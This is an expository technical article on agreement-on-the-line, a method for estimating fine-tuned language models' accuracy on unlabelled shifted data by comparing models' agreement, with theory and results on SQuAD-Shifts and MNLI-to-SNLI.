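# Agreement-on-the-line for fine-tuned language and foundation models

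## Background: estimating accuracy on new data without labels

Agreement-on-the-line is a regularity in the answers of neural networks that can be used to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. The method compares the answers of several models with one another instead of with correct labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) described it for networks that had mostly learned their task from scratch. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Mehra, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested it on fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models: the language models GPT-2, OPT, BERT and Llama 2, and CLIP, which links images with text.

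In a typical case, a team has fine-tuned a question-answering model on Wikipedia passages, using questions and correct answers that people wrote. The team now wants to run the model on Amazon product reviews. Reviews and questions are easy to collect, but the correct answers have to be written by hand, and nobody has done this. Without these answers, the team needs another way to estimate how often the model will be right.

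A model's score on Wikipedia is, by itself, a poor guide to its score on other text. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) paid for answers on Amazon reviews so they could measure the drop. A large BERT model fell from 92.7 points out of 100 on Wikipedia to 80.8 on the reviews, and an older system, AllenNLP BiDAF, fell from 77.2 to 56.2. XLNet scored highest on Wikipedia but only fifth highest on the reviews. Without the Amazon answers, they could not have measured these drops or the change in ranking.

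Learning theory does offer guarantees, usually in the form

$$|\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}| \le d,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two sources of data are. These guarantees cap the change in accuracy but leave open where under the cap a given model will land, and the cap is usually too high to be of use.

The subscripts ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution. ID data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, here Wikipedia. OOD data come from a related but different source, here the reviews. The team has some labelled ID examples that it kept out of training (a validation set), unlabelled OOD examples, and several models fine-tuned for the same task. It wants to know each model's OOD accuracy.

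### Base models, heads and fine-tuning

A base model is a network already trained at length on general data. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trained one on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the network predict them. The trained network turns a text into lists of numbers that capture much of its meaning, but it doesn't yet answer questions or sort texts into categories.

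For that it needs a head, a small output layer added for the task. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters and represents a text as 768 numbers. A head that chooses among three labels multiplies those numbers by a matrix with three rows, which adds 2,304 weights. A question-answering head is smaller still, with one vector for scoring each word of the passage as a possible start of the answer and another for scoring it as a possible end. The base model's weights are already trained, but the head's weights commonly start as random numbers.

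Fine-tuning then adjusts weights on labelled examples of the task. Linear probing trains only the head and keeps the base model frozen, while full fine-tuning updates every weight in both. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares the two methods on ten shifts between image datasets. On average, full fine-tuning gave 2% higher accuracy on ID data and 7% lower accuracy on OOD data than linear probing. A team that chose between them by validation score would often have picked the method that was less accurate on the new data.

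Updating every weight of a very large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way round this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and train a correction to it, so that the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a $768 \times 768$ matrix and $r = 4$, the correction has 6,144 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is zero and training begins at the base model. Mehra and colleagues count LoRA as a form of full fine-tuning because it also changes how the base model represents its input and behaved like full fine-tuning in their experiments.

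### The text datasets

The question-answering experiments start from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). It contains 107,785 questions with answers on 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a stretch of text from the passage the question is about. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity", from a passage explaining that precipitation falls under gravity.

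In 2020, Miller, Krauth and colleagues built four new test sets, together called SQuAD-Shifts. They closely followed the original SQuAD collection process, with the same worker interface, instructions and time per task, but changed the source of the passages. They then ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the new questions. To check how hard the questions were, the graduate students and postdocs among them also answered about 1,000 from each set.

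| Test set | Passages | Questions | Average fall, models (F1 points) | Fall, people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | Wikipedia articles not in SQuAD | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | articles from 2015 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | posts from January 2016 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | reviews of home and kitchen products | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Human scores fell by about three points at most, so the Reddit and Amazon questions are still answerable. The models' much larger losses come from the change of text. The new Wikipedia text is hardly a shift, so it is useful as a control, because a good estimation method should estimate almost no drop there.

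The text-classification experiments use natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the MultiNLI corpus (MNLI), which contains 433,000 such pairs. One example matches "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with a sentence whose speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy, and the correct label is neutral.

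MNLI covers ten genres of English, but its training data includes only five: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. The MNLI-Mismatched test set uses the other five, which include fundraising letters, face-to-face conversations and the report of the 9/11 commission. SNLI, a Stanford corpus, differs more from the training data. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes its 570,000 sentence pairs, which are based on image captions.

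These two shifts differ greatly in size. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a strong model at the time, on MNLI. It scored 72.3% on new pairs from the training genres, 72.1% on the mismatched genres and 60.7% on SNLI. The same architecture scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI's own data, so SNLI isn't harder in itself. Because the mismatched set barely lowers accuracy, successfully predicting scores on it is weaker evidence that a method works than successfully predicting scores on SNLI.

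### Accuracy, exact match and F1

For classification, the score is accuracy, the share of inputs the model labels correctly. Answer spans need a finer measure, because two spans can overlap without being identical.

Exact match is the strict option: the share of questions on which the model's span equals one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit. It treats the predicted span and the reference answer as unordered collections of words and combines two fractions. Precision, $P$, is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference words that the prediction includes. Then

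$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The standard SQuAD scoring script ignores punctuation and articles. If the reference answer is "within a cloud" and the model answers "a cloud", the script compares "within cloud" with "cloud". Precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best score, then averages over all questions.

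Agreement is calculated in the same way as accuracy, but it compares two models' outputs with each other, so it needs no labelled data. For classification, it is the share of inputs on which the two models predict the same label. For answer spans, it is the average F1 overlap between the two models' answers. For example, if one model answers "within a cloud" and the other answers "a cloud", their agreement on that question is 2/3, whatever the right answer is.

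### From accuracy to agreement

The method grew out of an earlier finding about accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several tasks, mostly image classification, and measured each model's accuracy on both ID and OOD data. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, with one point per model, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts.

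CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later test set that imitates it. Across 1,060 models, the line relating accuracy on the two had an R² of 0.997, where R² is the share of the variance that the line explains and 1 is a perfect fit. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line rather than off it. This regularity is called accuracy-on-the-line. The 2020 question-answering study had already found a weaker version in text, with an R² between 0.89 and 0.99 for the four SQuAD-Shifts test sets.

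The lines come out straighter after a change of scale, the probit transform. It replaces an accuracy by the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 84% becomes roughly 1, because about 84% of a normal distribution lies below one standard deviation above the mean. Mathematically this is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, written $\Phi^{-1}$. Accuracies can't go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line in plain percentages soon runs into a wall; the transform stretches the two ends of the scale out to infinity. For the shift from SQuAD to Amazon reviews it raised R² from 0.89 to 0.94. With it, accuracy-on-the-line reads

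$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b,$$

with one slope $a$ and one intercept $b$ for all models on a given shift.

Given $a$ and $b$, one could calculate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. But fitting the line requires the OOD accuracy of at least a few models, and measuring that requires OOD labels, which are unavailable here. One also cannot assume that the line exists, because some shifts have none.

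Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without labels. They plotted the agreement of pairs of models on ID data against their agreement on OOD data, using hundreds of neural networks and more than 20 distribution shifts. They report three properties.

1. Where ID and OOD accuracy lie close to a line (an R² of at least 0.95), ID and OOD agreement lie close to a line too.
2. In those cases the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
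3. Where accuracy follows a line only weakly (an R² of 0.75 or less), agreement is similarly scattered.

The second property makes estimation possible, since agreement needs no labels and its line can stand in for the accuracy line. The third serves as a warning, because a scattered agreement plot suggests that there is no accuracy line. The cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.75 are only a convenient way to sort the cases, because the match between the lines improves gradually as R² rises.

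Four of the measured shifts show how good the match is. The fMoW data are satellite images, with images from later years as the OOD part. ImageNetV2 is a re-collected test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Camelyon17 consists of tissue samples, with samples from a hospital absent from the training data as the OOD part.

| Shift | Slope: accuracy / agreement | Intercept: accuracy / agreement | R²: accuracy / agreement |
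|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW | 0.952 / 0.954 | −0.163 / −0.121 | 0.998 / 0.995 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 / 0.972 | −0.309 / −0.274 | 0.997 / 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 / 0.839 | −0.287 / −0.226 | 0.999 / 0.996 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 / 0.381 | 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.263 / 0.226 |

For a model with 84% ID accuracy on fMoW, these coefficients give an OOD accuracy of about 78% from the accuracy line and about 80% from the agreement line. On CIFAR-10.2, a model with the same ID accuracy would get about 68% from the accuracy line and 73% from the agreement line. This error of four or five points is moderate, but it occurs even though both R² values are above 0.99, so a high R² for the agreement line doesn't guarantee that it matches the accuracy line.

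On Camelyon17, by contrast, the accuracy and agreement lines have nearly the same slope, but this doesn't help estimate OOD accuracy because each line explains only about a quarter of the variance. Miller, Taori and colleagues had found models with 95% ID accuracy on this dataset whose OOD accuracy ranged from 50% (chance level) to 95%.

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the differences in slope could be due to which models they happened to include. For each shift with a strong line, they drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models and recorded the difference in slope. The middle 95% of the differences included zero for every such shift in their main comparison except CIFAR-10.2. This is weaker evidence than the closeness of the coefficients themselves, because subsets of ten models give wide intervals, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with a small real difference.

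Unlike accuracy-on-the-line, the match between the two lines seemed to occur only in neural networks. The accuracies of random forests, kernel methods and other classical models fell on the common line, but the agreement between these models followed a line with a different slope. In one early test, the match also held for language models. Among 99 SQuAD models, agreement on Wikipedia and agreement on Amazon reviews followed a line with an R² of 0.94. ALine-D, one of two algorithms the group built on the match to estimate accuracy, was off by 0.028 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the 99 models came from a public leaderboard, where many teams had entered systems of very different design.

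### What changes with fine-tuning

Most of the image networks in the 2022 study started from random weights. In the CIFAR-10 collection, only 29 of 467 had been pretrained on ImageNet. Two randomly initialized networks start with different weights, and they typically train for tens or hundreds of epochs (full passes through the training data), which gives their weights a long time to diverge further.

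Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights train separately for much less time than models trained from scratch. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs on a standard set of language tasks. Their repeated runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of the head. As *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) points out, starting from pretrained weights removes one source of randomness, the different starting points.

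The weights also stay close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) reports that fine-tuning on the same kind of language tasks took between 100 and 10,000 update steps, and that the weights ended up far closer to the pretrained ones than two random initialisations would be to each other. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), models fine-tuned on 36 different tasks stayed close to their starting checkpoints. That comparison uses a two-dimensional projection of one block of the network, which can hide movement in other directions. Linear probing doesn't change the base model at all, so any two models differ only in their heads.

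Models with nearly the same weights can still give different answers, so these distances don't show how often the models disagree. The method depends on that disagreement. If ten fine-tunes of one base model make the same mistakes on the Amazon reviews, their agreement there will be high even if their accuracy is low, and the agreement line will lie above the accuracy line it is meant to replace. Mehra and colleagues set out to determine whether light fine-tuning leaves enough disagreement for the two lines to match.

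## Why agreement can stand in for accuracy, and why light fine-tuning puts this at risk

Two models give the same answer when both are right or when both make the same mistake. In classification, their agreement is therefore

$$\text{Agr} = P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both wrong, same answer}).$$

Two models' accuracies don't determine how often they agree. If each is right on 60% of inputs, their agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how many mistakes they share.

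Suppose two models perform a task with three labels, and each model's accuracy falls from 80% on ID data to 60% on OOD data. If they err independently and spread their errors evenly over the two wrong labels, both are right on 64% of ID examples (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4%. Half of those wrong answers match, so the models agree on 66% of ID examples. On OOD data, the same calculation gives 44% agreement (36% + 8%). If the models instead make identical errors, they agree on every example in both datasets, and their agreement on unlabelled data does not reflect the 20-point drop in accuracy.

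| Errors of the two models | Both right, ID → OOD | Both wrong with the same answer, ID → OOD | Agreement, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% → 36% | 2% → 8% | 66% → 44% |
| Partly shared | 73% → 47% | 7% → 13% | 80% → 60% |
| Identical | 80% → 60% | 20% → 40% | 100% → 100% |

In the middle row, the models fail together more often than they would by chance, by just enough that agreement equals accuracy on both ID and OOD data, so the pair's point lies exactly where the accuracy points lie. The independent pair also falls on the accuracy line if that line has a slope of about 0.94 on the probit scale. When two models make nearly identical errors, their agreement hardly falls on OOD data, so their point lies close to the diagonal on which OOD equals ID. A line fitted through such points would wrongly estimate that the model with 80% ID accuracy is still right about 80% of the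 time on OOD data.

Answer spans work much the same way, though the identity is inexact because F1 gives partial credit. A passage contains so many possible wrong spans that two independent mistakes seldom coincide, so the "both right" term accounts for most of the agreement.

Light fine-tuning could produce the case in the bottom row of the table, because models fine-tuned from the same base model may revert to their pretrained behaviour on unfamiliar data, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* suggests.

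### When agreement equals accuracy

Research on the middle row began with ID data. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate samples disagree on new inputs about as often as either one errs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same result when both networks saw identical training data and differed only in their random seed. One of their experiments used ResNet18, a standard image network, with 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 100 models for each way of making the runs differ.

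| What differed between runs | Accuracy | Agreement | Gap (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 66.4% | 65.2% | 1.2 | 0.044 |
| Training data | 65.9% | 64.6% | 1.3 | 0.049 |
| Starting weights | 66.3% | 69.3% | 3.0 | 0.098 |
| Order of the data | 66.5% | 69.8% | 3.3 | 0.101 |

On many inputs the runs disagree more often than they err, and on many others less often, but these differences cancel out across inputs. The data therefore don't fit the obvious explanation that every input is either so easy that all runs get it right or so hard that they all guess at random, because agreement would then equal accuracy on each input.

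Jiang and colleagues explain this balance by calibration. In their theory, each of a large number of training runs casts one vote on every input. The runs are collectively calibrated if, among all inputs where a label gets a share $q$ of the votes, that label is correct a share $q$ of the time. Voting is used only in this theory, and the method for estimating OOD accuracy never combines the models' answers.

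The proof is short when there are only two labels, A and B. Consider all inputs on which 70% of the runs choose A and 30% choose B. Two runs picked at random disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Because of calibration, A is correct on 70% of these inputs and B on the other 30%, as if the true label were the vote of one more run. A random run errs with probability 0.3 when A is correct and 0.7 when B is correct, so its error rate on these inputs is also 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If a share $q$ of the runs choose A, both rates equal $2q(1-q)$. They match for every $q$, so they also match when averaged over all inputs.

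A second theorem shows that when calibration is imperfect, the expected gap between agreement and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, which adds up the mismatch over all vote shares. In the table above, the two settings with larger gaps also have about twice the calibration error. The bound is loose, though. For runs that differ in starting weights, it allows a gap of 9.8 points, but the actual gap was 3.0.

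Nothing in the proof requires the test data to resemble the training data, so the result would hold on OOD data if the runs were also calibrated there. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and a team that has labels can measure accuracy directly. They also show that if a share $p_k$ of the runs votes for label $k$ on an input, expected agreement on that input is $\sum_k p_k^2$, which doesn't depend on the correct label. Suppose there are two labels, and label A is correct with probability 0.7 but only 20% of the runs vote for it. Expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%, while expected agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%.

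Kirsch and Gal's experiments suggest that this worry has some basis. They took 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on the shifted data. But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error kept rising almost in a straight line with disagreement. So the relationship between error and disagreement held up better than the proposed explanation for it. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat in the published version of their work.

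The same theory can be written in terms of bias and variance, which brings out what is at stake for fine-tuned models. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) shows that expected disagreement equals the variance of the runs' answers, meaning how much they scatter around their average vote, and that the error rate equals half the risk, their expected squared error. Risk is squared bias plus variance, so a little algebra gives

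$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Agr}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{Acc}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{bias}^2 - \text{variance}\right).$$

Bias here is the distance between the average vote and the truth. Fine-tuned models that all inherit the base model's mistakes have a large bias and very little variance, so their agreement is higher than their accuracy.

*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) explains why agreement can equal accuracy without relying on calibration. It compares the features that 20 ResNet18 networks learned from different random subsets of CIFAR-10, where a feature is a main direction of variation in a network's last hidden layer. A few features occurred in many images, followed by a long tail of rare ones, and the common features were the ones most networks learned. From a simplified model with these properties, the paper derives that agreement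 equals accuracy, and it also constructs data for which this doesn't hold. The more features two networks shared, the higher the minimum share of errors they had in common. Linear probes on one base model share all their features, which is a reason to expect that their agreement won't match their accuracy.

However, some evidence suggests that pretraining doesn't remove useful disagreement by itself. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues also trained networks on PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and tested each network on the styles it hadn't seen. Networks pretrained on ImageNet kept agreement roughly equal to accuracy for all but three pairs of training and test styles, often doing better than networks trained from scratch. This surprised the researchers because they had expected pretrained networks to favour the same features and rarely disagree.

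The type of pretraining may matter, however. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) used agreement to rank models by accuracy on PACS. This worked best for models pretrained with labels and less well for models pretrained with CLIP, even though three rival methods improved with CLIP. They suggest that agreement tracks accuracy more closely after labelled pretraining, but didn't test this explanation separately.

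### Why matching lines ask for less than calibration

Agreement-on-the-line doesn't require agreement to equal accuracy. Suppose two models $h$ and $h'$ lie on the accuracy line, and their agreement lies on a line with the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$. Define the gap between accuracy and agreement on the probit scale as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}(h'))}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}(h,h')).$$

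Averaging the two accuracy equations and subtracting the agreement equation removes $b$ and leaves

$$\text{gap}_{\text{OOD}} = a \cdot \text{gap}_{\text{ID}}.$$

Baek and colleagues derive this relation without the probit transform, for simplicity, but the algebra is the same. If the ID gap is zero, as calibration implies on average, the OOD gap is zero too. A non-zero gap is not a problem as long as the shift scales it by the slope. In the three-label example, the models with independent errors have a gap of 0.43 on ID data and 0.40 on OOD data, and the ratio is the slope of 0.94 mentioned above.

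Under this relation, models can also share most of their mistakes and still lie on the accuracy line. With the same fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% and the same slope of 0.94, two models that agree on 95% of ID inputs lie on the line if they agree on about 84% of OOD inputs, but not if their agreement stays near 95%. The risk in light fine-tuning is therefore more that agreement won't fall when accuracy does than that it starts out high.

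Baek and colleagues checked the relation on 468 random pairs of networks, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set, as OOD data. Most pairs had non-zero gaps, but the OOD gaps still closely followed the ID gaps along a line. This also held for pairs with different architectures and for checkpoints saved every five epochs from a single training run. Calibration can't explain these cases, because the theorem covers only two independent runs of the same training procedure.

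Pairs of excellent models would match the accuracy line almost trivially, because a model's agreement with a perfect classifier is simply its accuracy. But in these experiments pairs of poor models matched it too, so the match doesn't arise just because good models are mostly right. Baek and colleagues leave the reason open. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes more broadly that the earlier studies of agreement it reviews don't establish when independently trained models will agree.

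### A simple model in which the line can be proved

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, chose a setting simple enough for proofs. Inputs are Gaussian vectors, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The model is a two-layer network,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\, a^\top \sigma\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the input and $\sigma$ a fixed non-linear function. The first-layer weights $W$ are random and stay frozen, giving $N$ random features. Only the output weights $a$ learn, by least squares, with an optional ridge penalty $\gamma\lVert a\rVert^2$ that keeps them small. A distribution shift changes the covariance of the inputs.

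Since the outputs are numbers, disagreement here is the mean squared difference between two models' predictions. Lee and colleagues define three kinds, according to what the two models share:

- Independent disagreement: the models share neither random weights nor training examples.
- Shared-sample disagreement: they have the same training examples but different random weights.
- Shared-weight disagreement: they have the same random weights but different training examples.

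They then vary the number of features while holding the ratio of input length to training examples fixed, and ask whether disagreement on the shifted data is a linear function of disagreement on the original data. The results hold in the limit where the input length, the number of examples and the number of features all grow in proportion.

| What two models share | More features than examples, no ridge | More features than examples, with ridge | Fewer features than examples, no ridge |
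|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | exact line | approximate line | no line |
| Training examples | exact line | approximate line | no line |
| Random weights | no line | no line | no line |

The lines appear because, with more features than examples and no ridge penalty, the formulas for independent and shared-sample disagreement each contain only one term that changes with the number of features. This term is the same on both kinds of data up to a constant factor, so eliminating it leaves a straight line with that factor as its slope. Shared-weight disagreement contains two such terms that vary differently, so no single line can relate the two kinds of data. With fewer features than examples, other parts of the formulas also depend on the number of features, and the lines disappear.

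A ridge penalty makes the relation inexact. The deviation from the line has an upper bound that shrinks to zero as the penalty does, so a lightly penalised model still falls close to the line.

Where the disagreement line is exact, it has the same slope as the line for prediction error, as in the experiments of Baek and colleagues. The intercepts can differ, however, because the intercept for shared-sample disagreement is always zero, while the one for error may not be. An estimate that used both the slope and the intercept of the disagreement line could then be off by a constant amount, even with perfect data.

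Lee and colleagues trained random-features models on 1,000 images at a time from CIFAR-10, a small version of ImageNet, and Camelyon17, the tissue images on which accuracy-on-the-line had failed before. Disagreement followed a line on all three shifts, but prediction error showed no clear line, least of all on the last two. They attribute this to a change in the relation between image and label, in addition to the change in the images. Disagreement is computed without labels, so it can't reveal such a change. This conflicts with the third property that Baek and colleagues report, that agreement doesn't follow a line whenever accuracy doesn't. At least in this simpler setting, a clear line in unlabelled data doesn't prove that accuracy follows one too.

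The theory's setting is very different from that of a fine-tuned language model, which chooses among labels or spans, has dozens of layers, and reads text, whose representations nobody expects to be Gaussian. In the theory, the first layer is random and least squares completely determines the output layer, whereas in fine-tuning the output layer, or head, is the part that starts out random.

Linear probes that share a base model but differ in their training examples are closest to the shared-weight case, for which the theory doesn't predict a line. If two probes with the same features and examples were trained all the way to the least-squares solution, they would have the same head regardless of their initial weights, and so would never disagree. In practice, training stops well short of that solution, so the probes can still disagree.

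### Why a random head might matter

In the 2024 experiments, different random heads brought the agreement line closer to the accuracy line than different data orders or subsets did. Mehra and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work. The following derivation from ordinary linear regression is consistent with their result but isn't one of their findings.

Take a linear probe with a single output and a squared loss, trained by gradient descent on all the data at once. The base model turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, which are centred so that their mean is zero. Choose a direction in the space of features along which the ID data have variance $\lambda$ (formally, an eigenvector of their covariance matrix). Let $w_t$ be the head's weight along this direction after $t$ steps and $w^*$ the best possible weight. The gradient there is $\lambda(w_t - w^*)$, so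 each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $t$ steps,

$$w_t = \left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t\right] w^* + (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, w_0.$$

The second term is what remains of the random start $w_0$. After 100 steps, the fraction left is about 0.00003 if $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.99 if $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$. So the random start disappears almost at once in directions where the ID data vary a lot, but persists where they hardly vary.

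A shift can make the data vary much more along those neglected directions. For instance, features that respond to first-person complaints might barely vary across Wikipedia articles but vary a great deal across product reviews. Suppose two heads start one unit apart in each of the two directions above, a strong one with variance 1 and a weak one with variance 0.001. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, they are practically identical in the strong direction but still 0.99 apart in the weak one. On ID data, this makes their outputs differ by only about 0.03 (0.99 times the square root of 0.001), too little to flip many answers. If the shift raises the variance of the weak direction to 1, the typical difference grows to 0.99.

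Accuracy falls for the same reason. In the weak direction, each head has learned only 1% of the weight it should have, and its actual weight there is mostly noise. When the shift makes that direction matter more, the heads make more mistakes. Their noise differs, so their mistakes differ too, and agreement falls along with accuracy.

If both runs instead start from the same head and differ only in the order or selection of training examples, the leftover $w_0$ still causes errors on the new data, but it's the same in both heads, so they tend to err together. Changing the order or selection does little to prevent this, because every gradient step for a linear head is a weighted sum of the features of training examples, with both the usual classification loss and squared loss. A direction in which no example varies therefore never gets an update, and one in which they vary slightly gets a slight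 update. The shared errors would make agreement too high on OOD data while leaving ID agreement almost unchanged.

This explanation would also help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. In the CIFAR-10 table above, changing the training data brought agreement closer to accuracy than changing the starting weights did. Mehra and colleagues point out that this earlier result concerns agreement within one distribution, and they suspect that the random start matters mainly for agreement on OOD data, which is where the leftover weights would affect predictions.

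Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so the formula above no longer applies exactly. Different random heads can still lead to different features, because the training signal that reaches the base model passes through the head and is proportional to the head's weights. Different heads therefore push the base model in different directions from the first step.

Published theory supports one part of the argument, that weights which do little harm on ID data can determine how a model performs on OOD data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) analyses linear classifiers that put weight on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label. It shows that a shift along those features breaks accuracy-on-the-line when the nuisance weights are large enough, the shift pushes against them on average, and the classifier's margins are small. The weights in that analysis are learned rather than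 left over from random initialisation. The result is also a warning, because weights exposed by a shift can destroy the accuracy line on which the method depends.

The argument explains why random heads should create more OOD disagreement than reordering, but not why they create the amount needed to make the agreement line coincide with the accuracy line. That amount depends on the size of the starting weights, since larger weights would leave more noise behind. One could test the argument by training linear probes for a very long time. With $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, less than 1% of the starting weights remains after 50,000 steps, so random heads should lose much of their advantage.

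## Building the ensemble from one pretrained model

A team that fine-tunes one base model several times can change three things between runs: the starting weights of the head, the order of the training examples, and the choice of examples. The runs together form an ensemble, which here means a set of models whose answers the team compares in pairs but never combines. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* compares ensembles built in each of these ways, with one thing changed at a time:

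- Random heads: every run draws new starting weights for the head and sees the same data in the same order.
- Data ordering: every run starts from the same head and sees the same data, but shuffled differently.
- Data subsetting: every run starts from the same head and trains on its own random sample, which is 10% of the training data in the main experiments.

In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version of *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, the group also listed hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) as a source of differences and wrote that random heads alone are typically enough. In 2024 they concluded that only random heads work reliably.

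Some recipes start from a fixed head instead of a random one. With CLIP, for example, one can build the head from the model's encodings of the class names, so every run starts from the same weights.

The models also need to differ in ID accuracy, because a line can't be fitted to points that all lie in one place. Random seeds alone may not provide enough spread. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, and every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunes of the smaller BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task. The measured error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, mostly from noise due to the limited test set. The estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution was only 0.21 points, compared with 2.08 for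 the larger BERT. Mehra and colleagues therefore trained the models in each ensemble for different lengths of time, and report that this extra variation didn't affect their observations.

### The comparison

For the language experiments, Mehra and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M in 450 runs. They repeated the question-answering part with BERT. They trained the question-answering models on SQuAD for up to 20 epochs and tested them on the Amazon and Reddit questions from SQuAD-Shifts. For text classification, they trained the models on MNLI and tested them on SNLI. They also trained linear probes for text classification, but not for question answering, where probes performed poorly.

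The image experiments use an open version of CLIP, mostly with linear probes. Their main test is CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images corrupted in 19 ways, such as by noise, blur or fog.

To score an ensemble, they estimated its models' OOD performance with ALine-D, which uses both the fitted agreement line and the agreement between each pair of models, and compared the estimates with the true scores. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the size of the error as a share of the true score, averaged over models. An error of a given number of points counts for more on a weak model, because five points is about 6% of an F1 score of 80 but 25% of a score of 20.

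| Base model and training | Shift | Random heads | Data ordering | Data subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, full | SQuAD → Amazon | 6.34 | 10.30 | 16.21 |
| GPT2-Medium, full | SQuAD → Reddit | 3.48 | 9.59 | 13.94 |
| OPT-125M, full | SQuAD → Amazon | 6.54 | 11.37 | 11.15 |
| OPT-125M, full | SQuAD → Reddit | 5.43 | 8.70 | 9.65 |
| BERT, full | SQuAD → Amazon | 14.70 | 16.55 | 22.13 |
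| BERT, full | SQuAD → Reddit | 8.62 | 9.16 | 18.64 |
| OPT-125M, full | MNLI → SNLI | 11.70 | 15.40 | 15.50 |
| OPT-125M, probe | MNLI → SNLI | 5.4 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT2-Medium, probe | MNLI → SNLI | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
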